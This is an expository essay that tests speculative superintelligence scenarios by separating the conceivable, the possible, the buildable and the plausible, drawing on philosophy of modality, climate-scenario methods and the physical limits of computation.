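# Imaginable versus plausible: how to test speculative AI scenarios against the limits of hardware and theory

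## Conceivable, possible, buildable and plausible: the terms and the example

Speculative AI scenarios describe futures in which machines do far more than people can, such as taking over whole fields of research, redesigning their own software, or making things that no human engineer knows how to make. Companies, governments and researchers use these scenarios to decide what to prepare for. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol, 2018) combines the many definitions already in use into a shared one, in which a scenario is a story about the future that should be both possible and plausible. People who argue about AI scenarios are often arguing about those two adjectives, and they do not always mean the same thing by them.

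Tim Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, objects to how people reason about superintelligence, a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at almost every cognitive task. He writes that they treat it as an abstract idea for philosophical thought experiments, even though computation is physical and needs chips, energy and money. Dettmers works at the Allen Institute for AI and is known for methods of fitting large models onto modest hardware. He thinks hardware has nearly run out of easy improvements, and he calls superintelligence a fantasy.

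In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) also hold that superintelligence would have limits, calling it "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". But they find no proven barrier to reaching it. They argue that present methods could perhaps lead to superintelligence without "fundamental theoretical blockers", though they add that the arguments for this are incomplete and inconclusive.

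Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a system roughly as able as a person across most cognitive tasks, and Genewein and colleagues use it that way. Dettmers thinks that a true AGI must also do physical work. He mainly argues against unbounded self-improvement, which Genewein and colleagues do not predict either. They note that frictions in finite systems typically bend explosive growth into an S-shaped curve. The two sides still disagree about how near the limits are, and "possible" and "impossible" are too coarse to describe that difference.

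### Models, chips and compute

Most large AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training a model means feeding it data and repeatedly adjusting the parameters to improve its predictions. Running it means holding the parameters fixed and computing an answer to a new input. A company trains a model once, at great expense, and may then run it billions of times.

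The usual design is the transformer, which cuts text into short pieces and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention gathers information from distant pieces, and a second step then computes on each piece separately.

Both jobs consist largely of multiplying and adding numbers. Each such operation is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP measures the amount of work, FLOP/s measures speed, and FLOP/J measures the work a machine does per joule of energy. For example, a chip that performs 10^15 FLOP/s while drawing 1,000 watts achieves 10^12 FLOP/J. Most of the chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), which carry out thousands of operations at once and depend on nearby memory to supply the numbers fast enough. A large data centre holds many thousands of them.

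Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a new method reaches a given result with a third of the FLOP, the same chips can do the work of three times as many. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute from three yearly factors, about 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten, or one order of magnitude a year. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. They warn that every factor is uncertain, and they cite one estimate of a factor of about six a year for algorithms alone.

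### Four grades

A thing is **conceivable** if someone can describe or imagine it without an obvious contradiction. A faster-than-light spaceship is conceivable because readers can follow a novel about one. An example from AI is AIXI, an agent that exists as a mathematical definition. It considers every computable world that fits its observations, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No agent can score higher on the measure of intelligence that Genewein and colleagues take as their guide. However, computers can only approximate AIXI, because its definition calls for a calculation that no program can complete. AIXI is therefore only conceivable, unless nature contains processes that no computer can imitate, which few researchers believe.

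A thing is **physically possible** if it is consistent with the known laws of physics, whether or not anyone could make it. A Dyson sphere, a swarm of collectors that captures most of a star's light, breaks no known law, though nobody has the materials or the means to build one. A machine with a person's general ability that runs on about 20 watts is also physically possible. The human brain already does this, so it is an existence proof, a working example that shows such a thing can exist, but it doesn't show how to build one.

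A thing is **buildable** if someone can name the steps that lead to it from present tools, materials and knowledge. Engineers could list the steps for a bridge across the Bering Strait, from Alaska to Siberia, or for a training run that uses every AI chip in the world. The training run would require buying or borrowing the chips, shipping them, finding the power and laying the cables. It is buildable even though nobody expects the chips' owners to agree to it.

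A **plausible** scenario is buildable, conflicts with no known limit, and has more than a negligible chance of happening by a stated date. A crewed Moon landing by 2035 qualifies, since governments have the rockets, the budgets and a schedule. For AI, a fair candidate is a steep fall in the price of what current models do. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware and algorithms together cut the computing cost of a fixed task by a factor of at least four each year. If that continues, a job that costs $1 billion today will cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They call some degree of this change highly plausible. The rate is open to dispute, but the claim includes a date and a mechanism, and several years of measurements support it.

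### Why a date and a route

Climate researchers make a similar distinction. In *Hamburg Climate Futures Outlook 2021*, Stammer, Engels and colleagues (2021) call a future merely possible if it could conceivably occur but has a low probability, and plausible if it could occur with appreciable probability. They applied these terms to deep decarbonization by 2050 and concluded that it was "currently not plausible", as reported by DKRZ (2021), the German climate computing centre.

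That verdict depends on two dates, the 2050 deadline and the 2021 evidence. Without a deadline, the question has hardly any content, since a great many physically possible things might happen in the next thousand years. The word "currently" limits the judgement to the evidence of 2021, so a later team with new evidence can reach the opposite verdict without contradicting the first. The Hamburg researchers found the route lacking because, although solar panels and electric cars existed, efforts to change society were far too weak to meet the deadline.

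Naming a route also gives a critic something to check. A forecast that gives the number of chips, their supplier and the year can be wrong about any of them, whereas "Superintelligence will arrive" includes no such details. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013) gives a related standard from foresight research, under which a scenario is plausible enough when it contains sufficient evidence to count as "occurrable".

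To call a scenario plausible is to judge that its chance of occurring passes a threshold, not to assign it a probability. A scenario with a 3 percent chance can pass the threshold and still be improbable, and two scenarios that exclude each other can both pass. The threshold depends on the stakes, because a chance of one in a thousand is negligible for a late train and alarming for a reactor accident. Assigning a probability requires a list of the outcomes that could occur. Scenario planners at Shell in the 1970s and 1980s avoided probabilities because nobody can complete that list over long horizons. Stammer and colleagues accept probability ranges for the physical climate but reject them for society as a whole, which they consider too complex.

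In ordinary speech, "probable" and "plausible" mean much the same thing. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) ran a simulated planning exercise about either further waves of coronavirus in the United Kingdom or the British housing market. They asked participants for "probable", "plausible" or "surprising" extreme values that an outcome might reach. Participants gave similar values for the first two words and more extreme ones for the third, and a follow-up analysis confirmed that they understood "probable" and "plausible" in much the same way. Derbyshire and colleagues argue that both words anchor people in past experience and present knowledge. This is a problem for AI scenarios, since most of them describe things without precedent. An impression that a scenario is plausible may reflect little more than its familiarity,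 which is a further reason to ask for the steps.

### Ceilings and bottlenecks

An obstacle can be a ceiling or a bottleneck. A ceiling is a limit that no design can pass, such as the limit that the speed of light sets on how quickly a signal can cross a data centre. A bottleneck is a shortage that slows progress now but that time or money could ease. For example, developers may run short of human-written text this decade, but Genewein and colleagues list several ways round this, including artificial training data, simulations and methods that learn more from less. They put fundamental limits in one table and, in another, pair each friction with whatever might counter it.

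Someone who mistakes a bottleneck for a ceiling will call a scenario impossible when a few new factories could make it happen. Bottlenecks may still matter as much as ceilings, because a ceiling can be too far above present practice to affect the next decade, while a shortage of electricity can delay a project well past its deadline. The two are not always easy to tell apart. Genewein and colleagues say they cannot yet tell which of the frictions they describe would only slow progress and which would stop it for years.

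Dettmers makes claims of both kinds. He describes a nearby ceiling when he says that the transformer is close to physically optimal. He also says that scaling (training larger models with more computing power) has one or two more years left, because the cost of each further gain now grows exponentially. He calls this a physical limit, but it is closer to a bottleneck. The two claims need different evidence, and one could be right and the other wrong.

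### The example scenario

The scenario below is invented. Nobody has forecast it in exactly this form, but its parts resemble ideas that researchers discuss.

- Claim A: one data centre runs a million AI researchers, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person.
- Claim B: these researchers make AI software a million times more efficient within a year.
- Claim C: within months they design and build a factory that assembles products molecule by molecule and can copy itself.

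Claim A amounts to 50 million years of one researcher's thinking per calendar year. Genewein and colleagues consider a similar case, with millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's systems. They find it hard to deny that such a population would count as superintelligent, even if no single member were cleverer than a person. But they question whether anyone can keep adding computing power for long enough.

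If the trend is a threefold improvement in algorithms each year, a millionfold gain takes between twelve and thirteen years. At sixfold a year, it takes nearly eight. Claim B is that the same gain happens in one year through recursive improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. If the process keeps speeding up, the result is an intelligence explosion, but Genewein and colleagues think that it could also fizzle out fairly soon.

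Claim C extends the scenario beyond the computer to a physical object, a molecular factory, and someone or something has to make the first one with existing tools. Genewein and colleagues write that even if AI advances far beyond human level, it will not necessarily be able to reshape matter at will with nanobots, which are machines of molecular size.

The claims form a chain because the researchers in claim A do the work in claims B and C. All three are conceivable. Whether each is also possible, buildable or plausible depends on the answers to nine questions.

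1. Does the ability to imagine a thing show that it is possible?
2. How much computation do the laws of physics allow per second and per joule, and how far below that do current chips operate?
3. How many chips, how much memory and how much electricity can industry supply over the next ten years?
4. What do theorems about computing, learning and prediction rule out for every machine, however powerful?
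5. Will the faults of current AI models persist, or will developers overcome them?
6. Can AI that improves AI software make up for a shortage of hardware?
7. How long does it take to get from a finished design to a working machine, given the experiments, tools and factories that lie between?
8. How much trust does an expert deserve who says that something cannot be done?
9. How do the separate judgements combine into a probability for a scenario with many steps?

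## What being able to imagine something shows about whether it is possible

All three claims in the example scenario are conceivable. How strongly this supports their being possible depends on the kind of possibility. Philosophers mostly ask about metaphysical possibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* gives the traditional definition, on which a claim is metaphysically possible if it is true in at least one possible world, a complete way everything might have been. Some of those worlds may have different laws of physics from ours, so even faster-than-light travel may be possible in this sense.

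David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, defends the step from conceivability to metaphysical possibility, but even he finds it very implausible that conceiving of something shows it is physically possible. Claims A, B and C are about machines in this world, so what matters is whether they are physically possible, and imagination can at best support the weaker conclusion that they are metaphysically possible. The debate is still useful because philosophers have explained in some detail how imagination goes wrong.

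### Missing a contradiction and picturing a situation

The modern debate starts largely from a 1993 paper by Stephen Yablo, which the commentary *Yablo's "Is Conceivability a Guide to Possibility?"* (2021) describes as perhaps the most cited in its field. On Yablo's account, a person conceives of something by imagining a situation and taking it to be one in which the thing is true. The thing then seems possible, much as a table seems to be there when someone looks at it. Conceiving of something is evidence that it is possible, but this evidence can mislead, as eyesight can.

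Chalmers refined this in 2002, and he briefly defines his terms in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*. A statement is negatively conceivable for someone who cannot rule it out by reasoning alone. It is positively conceivable for someone who can coherently picture a situation in which it is true. Either kind can be *prima facie*, meaning it holds at first glance, or ideal, meaning no better reasoning would overturn it. A flying pig is conceivable at first glance and almost certainly ideally conceivable too.

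Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, shows that something can seem conceivable at first and still be impossible. Mathematicians have tried to prove or refute it since 1742. Someone without a proof can rule out neither the conjecture nor its denial, so both are negatively conceivable for that person. Yet one of them is impossible, because the truths of arithmetic are the same in every possible world. Chalmers argues that picturing a conference at which experts announce a proof doesn't settle the matter, because it only imagines evidence for the conjecture, and experts can be wrong.

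He also discusses a puzzle about an infinite series of grim reapers. The first will kill you at one o'clock if you are still alive, the second at half past twelve, the third at a quarter past, and so on, ever closer to noon. You are alive just before noon, and only a reaper can kill you. You cannot survive to any moment after noon, because a reaper was due to kill you before then. But no reaper can kill you either, because an earlier one would already have done so. Each reaper is easy to imagine alone, and the contradiction appears only when they are together. A scenario with several parts can fail in the same way, so checking its claims one at a time would not show that they can all be true together.

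Chalmers concludes that failing to find a contradiction in a situation is weak evidence that it is possible. Being able to picture the situation is better evidence but still imperfect, and he expects a dependable link to possibility only for the ideal kinds of conceivability. So far the three claims have passed only the weakest test, which is that no one has found a contradiction in them.

### Water that is not H2O

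In lectures he gave in 1970, Saul Kripke argued that water could not have been anything other than H2O, even though it seems easy to imagine chemists finding that it was some other compound, XYZ. Being H2O is what makes a liquid water, he argued, so a liquid made of XYZ that filled the rivers and quenched thirst would be a different substance that looked and tasted the same. If he is right, we can seem to imagine something that is impossible, and careful reasoning alone cannot reveal the mistake, because nobody could discover that water is H2O without doing chemistry.

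Chalmers answers that the imagined situation is coherent but that people misdescribe it. Someone who knows no chemistry can reasonably think the rivers might turn out to contain XYZ. But given that the rivers actually contain H2O, it is wrong to describe the XYZ world as one in which water has a different make-up. On either view, people tend to imagine a thing by its outward signs, which do not determine what it is.

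### Transparent iron

Peter van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology" (1998) uses Yablo's account to argue for a limited scepticism about our knowledge of what is possible. Vallicella's *Notes on van Inwagen on Modal Epistemology* quotes him as granting that we know many everyday things to be possible, and points out that whatever is actual is possible. Someone who sees that the cat has escaped, for example, knows that the cat could escape. Van Inwagen doubts that we have such knowledge about things far from experience, and his best-known example is transparent iron.

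Suppose someone imagines a scientist receiving the Nobel Prize for creating transparent iron. The scientist thanks everyone who helped, then holds up a clear lump, and the audience cheers. *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021) explains that, by Yablo's standard, an imagined situation must contain enough detail to exclude the alternatives in which the claim is false. The ceremony lacks that detail, because the scene would look the same if the lump were glass and the scientist a fraud.

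To imagine transparent iron itself, a person would have to imagine how the atoms are arranged and why light gets through them. Ordinary iron is opaque because some of its electrons move freely through the metal and can absorb or reflect light of every visible colour. A transparent form would need an arrangement of iron atoms in which the electrons cannot do this. Van Inwagen thinks picturing such an arrangement takes the knowledge of a physicist who studies solids, and that philosophers who believe they have pictured it are deceiving themselves. He concludes that we do not know whether transparent iron is possible.

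Physicists have answered the same question for sodium, a metal that is normally opaque but becomes transparent at about two million times atmospheric pressure. They learned this by calculating how the atoms would pack together and by squeezing a sample.

Many descriptions of superintelligence show a result without explaining how the machine produced it. For example, a machine is asked about cancer and prints a cure a week later, astonishing the doctors. The scene would look the same if the machine had copied the cure from somebody's unpublished trial, so being able to imagine it doesn't show that a machine could discover one. To show that, a description would have to explain the computation, including how many operations the machine performs, what information it starts with, how it gets any information it lacks, and how it checks its answer.

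Claim A comes closest to meeting this demand. Human researchers and data centres already exist, so the missing details are mostly quantities, such as the FLOP, memory and electricity that each artificial researcher would need at 50 times human speed. Claim B has much less support. A millionfold gain means that a job which takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^18, and nobody has described software that could do this or shown that so little computation could be enough. Claim C would need to specify the positions of atoms, a supply of energy, and ways to remove heat and correct errors, but as stated it includes none of these. Eric Drexler's method for reasoning about unbuilt machines is an attempt to supply such detail.

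Describing an AI system in detail doesn't necessarily show that it could be built. The definition of AIXI specifies exactly what the agent does at every step, but no computer can run it.

### Similar cases and accepted theories

Van Inwagen's standard may be too strict. In a passage quoted in *Modal epistemology made concrete*, he makes the same demand about a purple cow. Few people doubt that there could be a purple cow, even though most couldn't describe the chemistry of its pigment. If not knowing the chemistry defeats their belief, the scepticism may spread to the ordinary knowledge that van Inwagen wanted to keep. *Modal epistemology made concrete* questions whether the scepticism would stay moderate, and argues that an account based on imagination can solve the problem with a distinction from Yablo.

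Hawke (2009), in *Van Inwagen's modal skepticism*, takes van Inwagen's side. He develops Yablo's account into a recursive one, in which people reach further possibilities from ones they already know. Hartl (2016), in *Modal scepticism, Yablo-style conceivability*, is more permissive. He argues that analogy with known cases and conceiving in Yablo's sense are both reliable guides to possibility unless there is a specific reason to distrust them. He also holds that the justification comes in degrees. A person who has seen one cup break has a strong reason to think that a similar cup could break, and a weaker reason to think that a steel mug could.

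Other philosophers hold that we have reason to believe something is possible if a well-supported theory implies that it is. For example, general relativity gave physicists reason to think black holes were possible decades before astronomers found one.

These approaches suit AI scenarios better than requiring a description of every atom, since engineers rarely have that much detail about anything they build. They also give different results for the three claims. For claim A, the known case is the brain, though the analogy weakens as a machine becomes less like a brain. For claim C, it is the living cell, which assembles proteins molecule by molecule and copies itself. But a cell makes a limited range of products, mostly in water, and evolution took a very long time to produce one. The analogy supports the existence of some molecular factories but gives almost no evidence about whether one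 could be built in months. Claim B has no close precedent. Software has become more efficient year after year, but never by a factor of a million in one year, and no accepted theory implies that it could.

### Floridi's claim that true AI is utterly implausible

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, accepts that "true AI" is logically possible but calls it utterly implausible. By true AI he means real general intelligence, like that of robots in films, as opposed to software that performs tasks without understanding them. He made the claim in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence Is H.A.L* (2015) and brought it to a wider audience in the essay *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016). *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (2022) gives the fullest account of his reasons.

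He begins with the word "could". An unknown relative could have died today and left you $10 million, because that involves no contradiction, but you would be foolish to spend the money. He borrows Bertrand Russell's example of a china teapot that orbits the sun and is too small for any telescope to find. Nobody can disprove that the teapot exists, but that is no reason to believe in it.

Floridi is right about this, and his point is close to van Inwagen's. However, it shows only that the case for true AI needs evidence. Floridi needs evidence too if he is to call true AI "utterly implausible". At one point he compares it to a calculation that would outlast the universe. That would be a serious objection if he supported it with an estimate of the computation required, but he gives none, and brains achieve general intelligence with modest power and within ordinary lifetimes.

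His other grounds are easier to check against events. One was that no program had passed the Turing test, in which a judge questions a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Floridi called the test a very low bar. In 2015 he promised to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal of the Loebner Prize, a Turing-test contest, by July 2018. None did, and in 2022 he still saw no real winner. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California San Diego, ran a version in which judges chatted by text for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. Judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona.

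This result removes one of Floridi's reasons but does not prove him wrong. He had compared the Turing test to a driving test, in which failing shows that a driver is unsafe but passing does not show that they are safe. The test conversations also lasted only five minutes.

Floridi also argued that nobody had any idea how to begin engineering true AI, partly because we understand so little of how our own brains work. That argument looks much weaker now. The transformer was introduced in 2017, a year after his essay. A single transformer model can hold a conversation, translate, write working programs and solve hard mathematical problems, whereas AlphaGo, the program he discusses, could only play Go. Developers got this far without first working out how the brain does these things. Genewein and colleagues and Dettmers disagree about how much further this approach can go.

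Floridi was partly right about computing power. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and he warned that such growth need not continue. He quoted a joke from *The Economist* that extended the growth in the weight of farmed turkeys until, within 6,000 years, they dwarfed the planet. A reply in The Next Web (2016) called the logic of Moore's law "unrelenting" and said that what has not happened yet may still happen, which is true of nearly everything. Improvement in computing power per dollar is the smallest of the three factors in Genewein and colleagues' estimate of recent growth, behind spending and algorithms. A slowdown in chips would therefore matter less than either side assumed, at least while the other two factors keep growing.

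In Public Seminar (2025), Floridi still compares talk of AI that "understands" to seeing faces in clouds, and calls it a new form of animism. A machine's behavior could not easily refute this position, because he already grants that machines will do more and more without any intelligence, including things beyond human ability. Because he grants this, his position does not count against the example scenario either. If a million machines do the work of a million researchers, claim A is true whether or not any of the machines understands the work.

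### Betz's three classes

The philosopher of science Gregor Betz has worked on a similar problem in climate research. Scientists cannot give a reliable probability for every future climate that matters, so they sometimes have to report what is possible. Betz calls a statement seriously possible at a given time if it is consistent with all background knowledge at that time. Often nobody has established whether a statement is consistent in this way, which leaves a third class of statements that have not been shown to be either possible or impossible.

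| Class | Condition | Example | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verified | Someone has shown that the statement fits what we know | Molecular machinery can copy itself, as living cells do | Admit | Admit |
| Merely articulated | Someone has stated it, and nobody has shown that it fits or that it conflicts | Claim C | Leave out | Admit |
| Falsified | Someone has shown that it conflicts with what we know | A factory copies itself without using any energy | Leave out | Leave out |

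In *Underdetermination, Model-ensembles and Surprises* (2009), Betz calls the strict rule modal inductivism and the lenient one modal falsificationism. Under the strict rule, scientists admit only futures they have shown to be possible, for example because a trusted model produced them. Betz finds this rule implicit in the third report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and argues that it is severely flawed because it leaves no room for surprises like the Antarctic ozone hole, which scientists' models had not predicted before its discovery in 1985.

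The lenient rule also has a drawback. In *What range of future scenarios should climate policy be based on?*, Betz notes that climate scientists following it cannot find a firm upper limit for future warming. He keeps the rule and argues that the lack of a limit calls for even more drastic cuts in carbon dioxide emissions.

Suppose a planner has to decide what to do about claim C. Under the strict rule, the planner drops it because nobody has shown that AI could design and build such a factory in months, and is unprepared if the claim turns out to be true. Under the lenient rule, the planner keeps it, along with many other futures that nobody has refuted. In one, the factory jams after an hour, in another it can make only sugar, and in a third it takes 200 years to design. The rule gives no way to rank these futures, and a planner who acts on all of them will soon run out of money.

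We know that molecular machinery can copy itself because cells do it. But it is only an assertion that a general-purpose version could exist, or that AI could build one within months. The claim about timing is probably the easiest of these to disprove, because a critic needs to find only one unavoidable step that takes longer.

By 2015 Betz had come to see the choice between the rules as a false one. He argues that verified, falsified and merely articulated statements all matter to decisions, and that scientists should report which is which. A planner who took this advice might fund research into whether claim C is possible without basing a budget on C.

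Philosophers still dispute how useful possibilities are without probabilities. Dethier's *Against possibilist interpretations of climate models* (2023) challenges the idea that possibilities can replace probabilities. Katzav defends the idea in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science* (2025), but grants that a poor account of possibility would undermine his defence. In *Epistemic possibilities in climate science*, he counts a statement as possible in the relevant sense if nobody knows it to be false and it is consistent with at least approximate knowledge of how things basically are. This test is somewhat stricter than the lenient rule, because someone first has to compare the statement with basic science.

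### How a "might" becomes a premise

A planner may admit claim C with the label "merely articulated", but the label can still disappear in the course of an argument. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) describes how this happened in debates about nanotechnology and human enhancement. In what Nordmann calls foreshortening the conditional, a writer starts a sentence with a technology that might arrive and ends it with a consequence that needs attention now. By the end of the sentence, the writer is treating the technology as something to prepare for, although nobody has given any evidence that it will come.

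One of Nordmann's examples is ageing. It is fair to say that if we could ever conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts that research will conquer ageing soon is already complicit in murder. Another example is molecular manufacturing. Some people argued that if it were achievable within 20 to 50 years, society must prepare for global abundance and a new kind of economy. *Against nanoethics*, a commentary on Nordmann's argument, applies the argument to molecular manufacturing too.

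Nordmann contrasts foreshortened conditionals with the claim that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if present warming trends continue. That claim leads people to ask whether the trends will continue and what could stop them, so they examine present evidence. They skip this step with a foreshortened conditional. Nordmann also warns against confusing what the laws of nature permit with what people can build.

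He also says that ethical concern is scarce, and that people should not direct it at futures that are not credible while present technologies need attention. He thinks some questions about radically altered human beings make no sense. Floridi agrees with him about conditionals, arguing that we would be in deep trouble if superintelligence appeared, but in even deeper trouble if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse did.

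In a 2008 reply to Nordmann, Rebecca Roache argued that ethicists who avoided speculation would leave scientific progress without guidance and would have to abandon some of their most important projects. She considered the amount of speculation a distraction and thought people should focus on whatever most promotes what is valuable. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, an unlikely outcome can deserve preparation if it would be bad enough.

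Roache makes the stronger case about whether unlikely scenarios deserve attention, since governments plan for reactor accidents that they do not expect. But she barely answers Nordmann's point about inference. She mentions his worry that these arguments make remote scenarios look more probable than the evidence allows, and sets it aside because it isn't a compelling case against speculation. That seems correct, but Nordmann can still be right about the faulty step. People need some idea of how unlikely an outcome is to decide whether it is worth preparing for, and foreshortening hides this. Grunwald takes a middle position, accepting speculation about future technologies as long as those who speculate make clear what kind of knowledge they are relying on.

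The example scenario can mislead when it moves from one claim to the next. Someone might write that a data centre could run a million fast researchers, and then that these researchers will need only months to design a molecular factory. In the second sentence, the writer treats claim A as settled and leaves out claim B. A careful writer would repeat the "if" each time, so that the reader could see how many conditions the scenario depends on.

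### Hansson's symmetry test

Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher who works on risk, proposes testing an argument that rests on mere possibility by trying to tell an equally good story for the opposite outcome. If you can, the two stories cancel, and the argument gives no reason to act in either direction.

Floridi raised a similar objection when a colleague argued that true AI may be possible because people once wrongly thought flight was impossible. He replied that one could replace true AI with anything in that argument, such as immortality. The same objection applies to many arguments against AI. A sceptic's claim that some undiscovered obstacle might stop progress gives no reason specific to AI, and neither does an enthusiast's reply that some undiscovered shortcut might speed it up.

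Claim C fails the test when it is stated without a supporting reason. AI might design a self-copying factory that escapes all control, but it might equally design a defence that makes such factories harmless. Someone who thinks one outcome is more likely has to explain why it is easier to achieve, perhaps because a defender must protect every place while an attacker needs only one. The argument then depends on that reason, which other people can examine.

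The test compares how well people can support two stories, but it doesn't account for how much is at stake in each. If one outcome is a wasted budget and the other is an irreversible catastrophe, equal support may still justify some precaution. The result also depends on how hard people try to tell the second story, and a vivid first story can make them stop trying.

The opposite of claim B is that each improvement in AI software makes the next one harder to find, so progress slows even with millions of researchers at work. This story is about as easy to tell as the original, and only evidence about the returns to research can decide between them. Claim A differs because its opposite is about quantities. A sceptic could say that one data centre cannot hold even a thousand such researchers, let alone a million, and anyone with figures for the brain, the chips and the power supply can begin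 to check this.

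## The physical limits of computation and how far current chips are from them

To check claim A, a sceptic needs to know how much computation one artificial researcher requires and how much computation a joule of energy allows. A joule is roughly the energy it takes to lift an apple by a metre, and a watt is one joule per second. A leading AI chip performs about 10^13 operations per joule. The laws of physics limit that number, as well as a computer's speed and memory, but some of these limits are so high that no engineer will ever come near them.

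### The energy cost of erasing a bit

A bit is the smallest unit of information, either 0 or 1. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule is enough to erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits.

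Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains why erasing a bit produces heat. The basic laws of motion never turn two different states of the world into the same state. When a computer resets a memory cell to 0, the cell looks the same whether it held 0 or 1 before, so the difference must now be somewhere else. If it went into another cell, the computer only moved the bit. If it went into the random motion of molecules, the computer erased the bit, and the extra motion is heat. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, reports that an experiment in 2012 confirmed the principle.

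Ordinary chips erase information all the time. An AND gate, one of the basic parts of a processor, takes in two bits and outputs a 1 only if both are 1. When it outputs a 0, the input could have been any of three pairs, and the output doesn't show which. Cooling the chip reduces the energy needed for each erasure, but the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the chip saves.

### Limits on speed, memory and distance

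Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin showed that, in quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs a time of at least πħ/2E to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ simple operations per second, or about 6 × 10^33 for each joule it contains. In principle it can reuse this energy, whereas the energy in Landauer's limit leaves as heat. Dividing the same energy among more processors doesn't raise the total speed, because each one runs more slowly.

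Hans Bremermann had earlier proposed a similar limit of about 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram of matter. Lloyd notes that other physicists criticised Bremermann's derivation, partly because Bremermann misinterpreted the relation between energy and time in quantum mechanics. Lloyd relies on Margolus and Levitin instead.

Jacob Bekenstein found that a sphere of radius R containing energy E can store at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. For one kilogram of matter in a sphere ten centimetres across, the limit is about 10^42 bits.

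Signals also take time to travel. None can go faster than light, which covers about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, runs at 1.83 billion cycles per second, and light travels only 16 centimetres in one of those cycles. A large computer therefore cannot synchronise all its parts at that speed, and distant parts have to work for many cycles before they receive signals from each other.

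### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd applied these limits to a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. By E = mc², a kilogram contains 9 × 10^16 joules. At 6 × 10^33 operations per second per joule, that energy allows 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, about 34 orders of magnitude more than the peak speed of a leading AI chip in 2026. Lloyd estimates that the one-kilogram computer could store about 2 × 10^31 bits.

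To reach this speed, the computer would have to turn all its matter into energy. Its memory would be a plasma at nearly 600 million kelvin, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. It would also have to get rid of its errors as heat. Even if fewer than one operation in ten billion went wrong, about 4 × 10^26 watts would have to flow through it, roughly the power output of the Sun. For a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit per atomic nucleus, Lloyd puts the limit at about 10^40 operations per second, which is still 23 orders of magnitude above the chip's speed.

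Even the calculated limits for the same machine differ widely. Bekenstein's formula allows it eleven orders of magnitude more memory than Lloyd's own estimate. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* accounts for gravity and derives speed limits that are lower than Lloyd's by three orders of magnitude for parallel computation and nine for serial computation.

Even a loose ceiling rules out some designs, since any that needs more than 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second from a kilogram is impossible. But it is almost no help in judging the designs below it. Markov illustrates this with Moore's law. Lloyd's limits would let it continue for another 150 years, and a similar calculation by Kraus gives 600. The chip industry's own roadmap at the time projected 10 to 20 years, because engineers run into other obstacles long before they reach fundamental limits. In 2004, for example,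 Intel cancelled a four-gigahertz processor because it would have been too hard to cool.

Markov finds a tighter limit in a 1988 result by Fisher about distance. On a flat chip, a signal that travels for t steps can reach an area proportional to t². Each processor in that area can perform about t operations in the same time, so at most about t³ operations can contribute to the answer. Ignoring constant factors, a job of 10^12 operations therefore takes at least about 10^4 steps on a flat chip, however many processors it has. Stacking processors in three dimensions reduces this minimum to about 10^3. The limit matters in practice because, as Markov notes, wires already account for most of the delay in a modern chip.

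Some limits that engineers treated as firm depended on assumptions they could drop. Chipmakers print circuits with light, and a standard formula implied that their lasers, with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, could not print details smaller than about 69 nanometres. They still used the same lasers for the 14-nanometre generation of chips, by changing the illumination and distorting the stencils to compensate for blur. An article in Asterisk cites a 2015 estimate that heat will make transistors switch at random once their gates are shorter than four or five nanometres. That number also depends on an assumption, the choice of material, and other semiconductors may allow smaller transistors.

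### Forethought's estimate

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, estimates how much further AI could improve beyond current systems. Forethought calls it a rough research note and is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions. The estimate for chips has five steps.

1. By Landauer's limit, one joule pays for about 3 × 10^20 erasures.
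2. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two of them and gives out one, so it loses about eight bits. Allowing a little for intermediate steps, Forethought rounds this up to ten erasures per FLOP.
3. Dividing 3 × 10^20 by ten gives a ceiling of 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J.
4. Current chips achieve about 10^13 FLOP/J.
5. The ceiling is therefore about three million times higher, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

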